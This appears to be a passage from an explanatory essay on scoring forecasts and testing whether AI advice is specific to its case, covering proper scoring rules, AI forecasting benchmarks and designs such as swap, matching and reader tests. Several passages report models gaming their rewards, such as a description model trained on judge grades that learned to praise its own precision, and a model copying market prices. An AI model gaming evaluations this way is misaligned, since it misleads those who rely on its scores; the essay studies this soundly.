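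Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One said about 20%, another said 80%, and the rest were in between. This disturbed Kent more than the official's misreading did. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and the board might have spent months agreeing on phrases without agreeing on what they meant.

The phrase covered every opinion on the board, which is probably why everyone could sign it. It also meant that when no attack came in 1951, that didn't show anyone had been wrong.

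Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied a few phrases to odds:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They wanted analysts to keep "possible" for matters where nobody could give odds, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. Kent replied that phrases such as "may well" let a writer hint at odds that the evidence couldn't support. But he admitted that the poets had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. The table never became a standard part of the estimates.

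Later evidence supports the poets on that point. Wark's survey of analysts, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions. In *How Much Better Can We Get* (2016), the psychologist Philip Tetlock lists the probability ranges that people attach to common phrases. "Distinct possibility" runs from 21% to 84% and "it might happen" from 9% to 64%, whereas "slam dunk" runs from 95% to 100%.

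In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock argues that it is rational for pundits to be vague, because the world will sometimes surprise them and vagueness protects their credibility with people who share their beliefs. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes his example of a forecaster who says aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow and is not wrong if they don't. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments instead require people to give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within a set time, so that somebody can score them.

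### Turning a sentence into a question

To score a vague statement, someone first has to turn it into a question that specifies an event, a date and a source for the answer.

| Elastic sentence | Event | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new café has real potential." | Its takings at least equal its costs, including rent and a normal wage for the owner's hours | First 12 months after opening | The accountant's year-end accounts |
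| "Inflation may remain a concern." | US consumer prices are at least 4.0% higher than a year earlier | March 2026 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' report for that month |
| "The rise in the tin company's shares may continue or may reverse." | The share price closes above today's price | 30 days from now | The stock exchange's published prices |

The forecaster then answers with a probability. The inflation question comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), and the other two are invented.

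Most of the effort in writing a forecast question goes into the details. If the café question didn't mention the owner's hours, an owner who worked 70 hours a week without pay could report a profit. The question also needs a rule for what happens if the café never opens. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests between AI systems, gives each system the criteria for settling a question and a paragraph of fine print.

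A sentence like "The new café has real potential" could be turned into several different questions, and a forecaster who chooses one after the outcome is known can always be right. The forecaster therefore has to accept one version beforehand. If they won't accept any, the sentence probably wasn't a forecast.

AI systems can write such questions in bulk, but not always well. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in the company's trials, models wrote ambiguous criteria and assumed that data existed when nobody collects it. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such faults.) Looking up the answers can also introduce mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool settled the questions.

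### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score for one forecast is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. If Kent's colleagues had given numbers, the one who thought an attack 80% likely would have scored 0.64 and the one who said 20% would have scored 0.04. Scores on 50 or 100 questions could show which of them was the better forecaster, but a score on one question can't.

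The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² otherwise, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any other report makes the expected score worse.

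The formula also shows how much hedging worsens a forecaster's expected score. A chatbot whose best estimate is 15% can expect a score of about 0.13 if it reports that number. If it reports 50% instead, it can expect 0.25, which is almost twice as bad. Reporting 20% would add only 0.0025 to its expected score. Forecasters can therefore round their numbers with little effect on their scores, which partly answers the complaint about bogus precision.

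Some sensible-looking scores aren't proper. Suppose an evaluator used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believed that an event had a 30% chance could expect an error of 0.42 by forecasting 30%, but only 0.30 by forecasting 0%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that such a score pushes forecasters to 0% or 100%. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% isn't strictly proper either, because it gives 51% and 99% the same credit.

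Even specialists can get this wrong. Kučinskas and colleagues work on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, and their article introduced an easier scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, wrote that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper. A reader pointed out that for a single question it equals the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome. The institute accepted the correction and explained that the ranking was unaffected. The index is convenient for displaying average Brier scores but unsuitable for rewarding single forecasts.

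The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would score minus infinity. This severity suits questions about rare disasters, but a single question resolved incorrectly can ruin a good forecaster's average. Paleka and colleagues show that when some questions are resolved incorrectly, forecasters can improve their logarithmic score by not reporting extreme probabilities, even when they believe them.

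### What the Brier score is made of

A good average can come from knowing about individual events or only from knowing how often such events happen. A standard formula, which Li, Li and Cong (2026) use in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, separates the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, we group the forecasts by stated probability and find the share of events in each group that happened.

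- Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share that happened. Despite the name, lower is better. A forecaster who scores zero is perfectly calibrated.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for all events together. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events, so forecasters can't change it.

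(Larger groups count for more in both averages.)

Imagine 100 events, of which 30 happen. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and four forecasters do as follows:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 30%, the base rate, every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 80% for 30 events, of which 24 happen, and 8.6% for the other 70, of which 6 happen | 0 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
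| Gives the same two numbers to events picked at random | 0.107 | 0 | 0.317 |

The forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the events happen. But those forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely, much as a Barnum sketch doesn't help anyone tell people apart. An evaluator who reported only calibration would therefore rank this forecaster equal to the informed one.

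The informed forecaster gave an 80% chance to 24 of the 30 events that happened (80% of them) and to 6 of the 70 that didn't (8.6%), a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The bottom row matters as much for AI advice. Its forecaster sounds as definite as the informed one but has no knowledge, and gets the worst score of the four. Invented detail earned higher uniqueness ratings and credit from some automated judges, but the Brier score penalises empty forecasts and penalises invented ones more.

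Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the uninformative forecast is better calibrated. Before a conclave of 100 cardinals, one forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because one cardinal in 100 became pope. The second forecaster's predictions were clearly more useful but worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%. The proper scores rank the second forecaster higher, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better) and a logarithmic score of −0.032 against −0.056 (higher is better).

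Resolution can also overstate a forecaster's skill when the questions are of different kinds. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the split suits repeated forecasts of the same thing, such as rain. Suppose half the questions are toss-ups and half concern rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who says 50% to every toss-up and 5% to every rare event has a resolution of about 0.05, but can't tell one toss-up from another. As with the likelihood ratio, the evaluator has to choose the comparison, and calculating resolution separately for each kind of question would be fairer.

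### Language models and the base rate

Li, Li and Cong compared language models with the base rate directly. They took 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet money on events, and gave six models each question with no news and no internet search. These are the Brier scores for questions settled from the end of June 2025 onwards:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
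| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 |
| Base rate every time | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 |

The Claude models beat the base rate by 11–15%, whereas the informed forecaster in the worked example beat it by 50%. The larger Qwen model was statistically indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one was worse. A user who saw the smaller model give a different, definite-looking probability for each question would have had no way of knowing that using the base rate every time was more accurate.

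The base rate is hard to beat here because the researchers calculated it from the outcomes, so no forecaster could have known it exactly. But some models' training data may have included some of the answers. The researchers chose their date to suit the Claude model whose training data end earliest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's data run to January 2026. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than the others, so any leaked answers probably didn't help it much.

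The ban on searching probably held the models back more. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, let 12 models search an archive of dated news articles before forecasting 230 events. Searching improved the Brier score of all 12. None matched Polymarket's own prices, which scored 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model. (Most of these questions had several possible answers, and the researchers had removed those the market considered nearly certain, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.)

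Developers can also train a model on settled questions with the score as its reward, so human raters' tastes play no part in the training. Turtel and colleagues, including Tetlock, trained copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions drawn from news events, using a different proper scoring rule for each copy. They tested the copies on 965 other questions. The table shows the untrained model and three of the five trained ones. Its last column gives the chance that a model assigned a higher probability to a randomly picked event that happened than to a randomly picked one that didn't.

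| Rule used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

All proper scoring rules reward honesty in theory, but they didn't produce equally good forecasters. The rule that concentrates on the middle of the scale did worst, perhaps because only 28.5% of the test events happened and most useful forecasts were well below 50%. The Brier and logarithmic rules did about equally well. Their small differences may be due to chance, since each model was trained only once in the main comparison.

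Training improved calibration much more than it improved the models' ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. Part of what they learned may therefore be the base rate, which is that events in news questions usually don't happen.

Training on outcomes is also noisy. If a model correctly gives a die a one in six chance of showing a six, then on any single roll it will score worse than either a model that gave 0% or one that gave 100%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) avoided this by rewarding small models for matching the market's price instead of the outcome. One of them came closer to the market's prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this method trains a model to imitate the market, so it can't show whether the model's forecasts add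 any information to the market's price.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. Metaculus tests this with questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, comparing a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals for each season, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

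| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is far too close to zero to show that either team was better. Individual professionals still took six of the top ten places, including the top four.

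Results from ForecastBench are similar. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level with them. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment to account for the different questions. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this weakness, because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

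These results come from specialised systems, not from asking a chatbot a question. The leading ForecastBench system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI then solved one. A good record on elections and interest rates is some evidence of a forecaster's skill with cafés, but a record on cafés would be better evidence.

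### How benchmarks mislead

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so researchers often test models on already settled questions and try to hide the answers. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this fails.

Some test questions give away their own answers. If a 2025 test included only settled questions and asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Researchers found similar problems in at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and 10% in another. Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited to older pages. A search for "Wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with the pandemic. An evaluator can prevent the first problem by keeping only questions that would have been settled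 by the time of the test whatever the answer. The search problem is harder to prevent unless the model searches a fixed archive.

Models can also copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows some entrants the market's price for questions taken from betting and forecasting sites. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of 122 matched them exactly. The forecasts were accurate, but the model had added almost nothing to the prices it was shown.

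*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared the entrants with the market price they had been given. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the 527 tests. The superforecasters and the leading AI system, Cassi, came closest to beating it. When ForecastBench gave its own baseline models the price, their typical Brier Index rose from 51.5 to 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by copying it unchanged. Metaculus prevents one kind of copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

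Contests create another problem. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts earn the best expected score, but they don't always give the best chance of coming first. Suppose 20 people enter a contest with 100 questions, each of which will turn out "yes" if one party wins an election and "no" if the other does. The election is a toss-up, so 19 of them honestly say 50% throughout and score 0.25. The twentieth answers as if one party were certain to win, and will score either 0 or 1. That forecaster's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the others', but they have an even chance of winning. Questions in real contests are less closely linked, but Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to deliberately playing for first place.

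A company that tests many models and keeps the top scorer may likewise be choosing one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single election or pandemic decides the result. Repeated testing can also mislead if the company stops at the first success. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's warning that with enough attempts, some AI system will beat the human benchmark by chance.

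### Easy questions and refusals to answer

Forecasters who have to give precise answers can still improve their scores by choosing easy questions. In the worked example, anyone who answered only the 70 unlikely events and said 8.6% each time would score 0.078. That is better than the informed forecaster's 0.103, since lower scores are better, but it takes no ability to tell which of those 70 events are more likely than others. A chatbot could do the same by giving the café owner a 97% chance that coffee prices will change next year. That forecast is useless, even though it is precise, has a deadline and is easy to check.

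The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the forecasters choose the questions, and to have every forecaster answer all of them at the same time. Forecasters who can choose when to answer can wait until the outcome is nearly clear. When this isn't possible, the evaluator can adjust scores for difficulty. ForecastBench gives less credit for doing well on easy questions and smaller penalties for doing badly on hard ones. Metaculus scores each forecaster against others on the same question and ranks them by the sum of these scores, not the average. In spring 2026, one bot had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions.

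An evaluator also has to decide how to score a refusal to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that many ordinary tests of AI models give a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. In forecasting, the danger is rewarding refusals instead. If the evaluator leaves unanswered questions out of the average, a forecaster can improve it by skipping the hard ones.

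If a refusal is scored as a forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, a forecaster never gains by refusing. Someone who honestly reports a probability of q expects a score of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. If they believe the chance is 50%, refusing and answering are equally good. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test that includes price charts with nothing to predict, notes that a heavier penalty for refusing would make answering 50% the better choice in that case. ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts with 50% and requires entrants to answer at least 95% of the questions. Turtel and colleagues penalized an unusable answer at least as heavily as the worst possible forecast.

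Forecasters can still admit ignorance under these rules. Someone who knows nothing about this café can give the share of new cafés that cover their costs in the first year, and say that the forecast is based only on that. But Kent's bare "possible" would count as a refusal.

### When the prose and the number disagree

A chatbot could give the café a 15% chance of success and surround that number with three paragraphs about an exciting opportunity. The owner might remember the excitement and sign the lease, and if the café then failed, the forecast would still get an excellent Brier score. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. Turtel and colleagues, for example, based the reward only on the final number and the outcome, so their training didn't directly reward text that agreed with the number.

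An evaluator could remove the number from an answer, ask readers what probability the remaining text suggests, and mark the answer down if their estimates are far from the number. The evaluator could instead score the readers' own forecasts. A developer could also have the chatbot state the number in its first sentence and explain what it means, as Kent did for readers of the intelligence estimates. He wanted them to understand that an "unlikely" event still had about a one in four chance of happening. The owner may need the opposite reminder, that a 15% chance of success means failure in roughly 17 cases out of 20.

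Li, Li and Cong warn that people can also trust precise-looking probabilities too much. A chatbot that gives a probability could therefore show its past Brier score on similar questions next to the score it would have got by always stating the base rate.

Advice is also hard to score because it usually depends on a choice. The specific answer to the café owner was a conditional forecast that the new café would have a 15% chance of covering its costs if the owner signed the lease. If the owner takes the advice and doesn't sign, nobody will find out whether the café would have covered its costs. An evaluator could score the forecasts for owners who sign anyway, but those owners may be unusually confident or well funded. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. Experts told Alexander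 that in November 2026, about a year after that test, the systems were probably still behind top human forecasters on conditional questions.

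## Testing advice and analyses that no later event settles

If the café owner follows the advice not to sign the lease, a scoring rule can't grade that advice. Other analyses, such as a review of a scientific paper or an opinion on who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, have no later outcome to check them against. An evaluator can still test whether such a text contains anything specific to its case. There are at least five ways to do this, and researchers have tried all of them on AI output to some extent.

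| Design | Procedure | Use on AI output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Compare how well a text fits its own case with how well it fits another | Reviews of scientific papers and personalised writing |
| Matching test | Have a judge pick the case that a text is about from a set that includes decoys | Descriptions of charts, with a model as the judge. Using human judges to test advice is still a proposal. |
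| Separate ratings | Ask whether a text is accurate, then whether it fits this case better than others | Partly: one survey asked about helpfulness and specificity |
| Reader test | Score the answers or forecasts that people give after reading a text | Paragraphs about trivia questions. Using it on advice is still a proposal. |
| Opposite-case test | Reverse the facts and see whether the conclusion changes | Reviews of papers. A variant for personal conflicts reverses the side that the user is on. |

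### Swapping in the analysis of another case

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known swap test of AI output in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* They had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then measured how many of its criticisms a human reviewer of the same paper had also made. They also used GPT-4 to match the criticisms. In a sample that people checked, about 78% of the matches GPT-4 reported were correct, and it had found about 88% of the real matches.

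The high overlap could have arisen just because GPT-4 and human reviewers make the same stock remarks about every paper. To check, the researchers paired each human review with GPT-4's review of a different paper from the same journal and broad field or, for ICLR, from the same year's conference.

| Criticisms that matched | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers, same paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |
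| GPT-4 and a human reviewer, same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| GPT-4 and a human reviewer, different papers | 0.43% | 3.91% |

At the journals, GPT-4's criticisms were about 72 times as likely to match a review of the right paper as a review of a wrong one, and at ICLR about 10 times as likely. These figures work like likelihood ratios, and they depend heavily on which wrong papers are used for comparison. ICLR papers are all about machine learning, so a request for tests on more datasets suits many of them.

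The criticisms that GPT-4 shared with human reviewers were therefore mostly specific to the paper. The test reveals much less about the 42% of its criticisms of journal papers that matched nothing any reviewer had written. Those could have been stock remarks or insights that the reviewers missed.

A model can also pass a swap test by putting a stock remark into the vocabulary of the case. "Try the method on more proteins" is a routine request, but it wouldn't fit a review of a paper about galaxies. Swapping between cases that are as alike as possible fixes this. It would prove very little if the café owner's analysis fit the owner better than one written for a dentist. A better comparison is an analysis written for another café of the same size. If the owner's own analysis fits no better than that one, the model has shown no knowledge of this particular café.

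Researchers who study personalised AI apply the same idea to the model's input. *PRIME* (2025) replaced each user's profile with another user's, using replacements that ranged from very similar users to very different ones. Performance fell on every measure. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaced single records from a user's history with another user's records of similar content. Matching the content helps separate the benefit of knowing the person from the benefit of having any example on the right topic.

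Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviews of different papers were more alike than human reviews were. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, the average similarity in wording and meaning between reviews of different papers was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The difference was much smaller among the conference's actual reviews, where those that a detector classed as fully AI-generated averaged 0.486 and the others averaged 0.467.

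This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because GPT-4 may have made specific points in repetitive language. A question that begins "How does the method handle" can still apply to one paper only. Similarity between reviews is a weaker measure than a swap because it doesn't show whether each review fits its own paper better than it fits the others. Repeating the swap would be a better way to find out whether current models write generic reviews.

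### Picking a case out of a line-up

In a matching test, the judge doesn't have to score how well a statement fits. As in the tests of astrology, the judge only has to choose a match, and the success rate from guessing is known. The clearest use on AI output is in *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to describe charts of data that change over time. A second model read each description and tried to pick the data it described from four sets of numbers. The first model's reward was the share of correct picks. The right answer was placed in each of the four positions in turn, so that a habit of choosing the first option couldn't help.

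The researchers compared this reward with the more usual one, a grade from an automated judge. They measured how often two other models could pick the right data from each description, and how often the description implied what a reference description had stated. These are the results on one of their two collections of test data:

| Training | Right data picked (chance 25%) | Reference descriptions implied |
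|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 29.6% |
| Rewarded for a judge's grade | 54.4% | 11.8% |
| Rewarded for correct matches | 70.9% | 40.0% |

The model trained to get high grades learned to praise its own work. One of its descriptions included several sentences claiming that every detail was precise and complete. Such claims can impress a grader, but they don't help anyone pick out the right data.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the decoys largely determine what a matching test measures. When they made decoys by shuffling or reversing the real data, the judge could find the real data 72.5% of the time without reading any description, because the decoys looked artificial. When the decoys were real data picked at random, the model scored better during training but wrote worse descriptions, because stating the approximate level of the numbers was enough to rule out the decoys. The best descriptions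 came from training with decoys that had nearly the same average, spread, minimum and maximum as the right data, so the model had to describe the shape.

But a harder test isn't always better. With eight options instead of four, the judge made more mistakes, the reward became noisier and the descriptions got worse on some measures. A human judge who can't tell five cafés' accounts apart would cause the same problem.

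### A matching test with 40 cafés

No published study seems to have asked people to match AI advice to the case it was meant for. In such a study, an evaluator could collect files from 40 café owners who are considering a second site, each with the accounts, the proposed lease and some notes on the area. A model would write one analysis per file, and an assistant would remove names and dates. A judge who knows the trade would then read each analysis and pick which of five files it was written for.

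The evaluator sorts the cafés into eight groups of five similar ones. The options for each analysis are the five files in its group. With five judges, each can receive only one analysis from every group, so nobody can work out an answer by elimination.

Judges who guess will be right one time in five, which gives 8 correct matches out of 40 on average. The chance that guessers get 13 or more is

P(13 or more) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(40−k), for k from 13 to 40

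which comes to about 4%. The chance of 12 or more is about 9%. The evaluator could therefore announce in advance that 13 correct matches will count as evidence that the analyses contain something particular to their cafés.

The test will miss a small amount of information more often than not:

| True success rate | Average number right out of 40 | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (guessing) | 8 | 4% |
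| 30% | 12 | 42% |
| 40% | 16 | 87% |

With 160 analyses and a threshold of 41 matches, the evaluator would detect a true match rate of 30% about nine times out of ten. Forty analyses are also too few to rank two good models. If judges match 13 of one model's analyses and 17 of another's, the difference could easily be luck.

Suppose the judges get 16 right, choosing the correct café 40% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time on average. A judge's choice then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The analyses clearly contain some information, but each choice is still more likely to be wrong than right.

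The most obvious way to cheat is to repeat details from the file, and removing names and dates won't prevent that. The specific answer to our café owner mentioned that the current café sells 180 drinks a day. If that number is in the file, a judge can match the answer to the file in seconds, and the test would reward the model for repeating what the owner had typed, as the palm reader did. Deleting such figures helps, but splitting each file is better. The model could receive the first two years of accounts, and the judges only the third year and the notes on the area. An analysis would then have to draw conclusions about the café that go beyond the pages the model had read.

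This makes the task much harder, so the evaluator needs a positive control, such as an experienced accountant's analyses of some of the same files. If judges can match the accountant's analyses but not the model's, the model probably missed things it could have found in the files. The evaluator should also include a few analyses by someone who hasn't opened any of the files. If judges match those more than one time in five, they are using a leaked cue.

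### Asking two questions instead of one

Separate ratings of accuracy and uniqueness are far cheaper than a matching test. The case for them is Greene's finding that people can recognise a generic description when a question draws their attention to it. Liang and colleagues came close to this design when they surveyed 308 researchers who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. More than half (57.4%) found the comments helpful or very helpful, but only 31.3% thought they were at least as specific as a typical peer reviewer's. A company that had asked only about helpfulness would have missed the second result. (The participants had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than most researchers.)

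The questions work better when asked about one statement at a time. For "Your rent would take up a third of your sales", an evaluator could ask whether this is true of the owner's café and whether it is true of most cafés. A statement would count as insight only if it were true of the owner's café but not of most cafés.

One person may not be able to answer both questions. The owner can check the first against the accounts, but an accountant with 50 café clients could answer the second better. The evaluator could also turn the rating into a swap test by showing the statement to other café owners and counting how many accept it.

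An automated judge may be a poor replacement for the owner. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied personalised research reports and asked four language models to predict which outputs the real users had liked. The models did no better than someone who always gives the most common answer.

Details that the model invented, or that the owner supplied, can still fool raters because they sound unique. A rater who likes an answer may also mark every sentence in it favourably, as Carlson's volunteers apparently did with the sections of their horoscopes. Separate ratings are therefore most useful as a first check for generic answers, before anyone runs a stronger test.

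### Scoring what the reader learns

A reader test scores a text by how well people answer questions after reading it, rather than by how they rate it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* to train Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that express how likely their claims are to be correct.

The researchers began with quiz questions that have known answers. For each question, they asked the model only for a paragraph on the subject. A reader then saw the paragraph and the question and gave a probability for each possible answer. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, which is a proper scoring rule. Training needed far more forecasts than people could supply, so another model acted as the reader, and the researchers used human readers for the final test. They told the readers to rely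 on the paragraph and ignore what they already knew.

| Model's training | Readers' answers that were correct | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct paragraphs | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right. Readers of the first model's paragraphs were nearly always confident but wrong about 40% of the time. The equal accuracy shows that the second model had no more knowledge, but its readers had a much better idea of when to doubt it.

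Even forecasters who always state the base rate are well calibrated, so Band and colleagues checked that the confidence levels varied widely and that readers were right more often when they were more confident.

Their reward didn't discourage padding. When asked for the term for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, the trained model gave "metalloids" a 70% chance. The last sentence of its paragraph expressed certainty that such a term existed, which was already clear from the request. An empty sentence like this has little effect on a reader's forecast, so it doesn't lower the score. *CapRL++* (2026) scores descriptions of images and videos by how many questions a second model can answer from them, and adds a penalty for length.

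An evaluator who counts correct statements instead of scoring readers can end up rewarding vagueness again. When Band and colleagues counted correct claims in short biographies, an intermediate version of their model got 44.5% right, compared with 39.9% for the model they had trained for correctness. They attribute the difference to the intermediate version's tendency to make less precise claims. A claim that an engineer worked in motor racing, for example, is more likely to be correct than a claim about which team they joined in 1981.

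When advice has no known outcome, the evaluator can ask about known facts that were hidden from both the model and the readers. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach with records of people's answers. One model summarises some of the answers, and a second model predicts others from the summary alone. In the café test, the evaluator could hide the third year of accounts and ask readers how likely it is that sales fell that winter, or that wages rose faster than sales. The readers' Brier scores would show how much they had learned about the café from the analysis.

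The evaluator would need to know how well people do without the analysis, because a reader who knows the field may guess correctly without it. Zhang and colleagues included such comparisons when they had a model forecast the next stretch of data from a description alone. On Australian electricity demand, the average squared error was 0.204 with the right description, 0.913 with no description and 0.912 when the model had learned from descriptions of the wrong data. The last two errors are nearly equal, so merely having some text to read did not help.

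Writers can also learn to include only what helps answer the questions. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this in a system that summarises users so that a second model can predict what they will do. When the reward depended on the second model's confidence, the summaries focused on a few decisive facts about users' activities and left out most other information. If the café questions were always about winter sales, a model could learn to write about winter sales and leave out the lease. The evaluator should therefore write many questions on different subjects and keep them secret.

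### Reversing the facts

The fifth design tests whether a conclusion depends on the evidence. If a model calls the second café "a real opportunity, with risks" when the first sells 180 drinks a day, and says the same when the first sells 420, its conclusion doesn't depend on the sales figure.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) applied this test to AI reviewers. They took 133 published papers and had a language model damage the reasoning in each in up to three ways. One edit overstated a finding, another added a result to the conclusions that the experiments didn't support, and a third weakened or negated a result while leaving the conclusion unchanged. They also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling.

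A good reviewer should criticise the damaged papers more than the originals, and the harmlessly edited papers about as much as the originals. The researchers measured how many comments in each review were about the work's soundness, how positive the review was and what score it gave. None of the 12 AI reviewing set-ups reacted significantly more to the damage than to the harmless edits on any of these measures.

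As a positive control, the researchers added a mention of the flaw to some reviews and lowered the scores, and their measures detected the change. Human annotators agreed that about 90% of the edits they checked had made the paper less sound, so the failure probably wasn't due to faulty edits. But the study's strongest models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old, and newer models may do much better.

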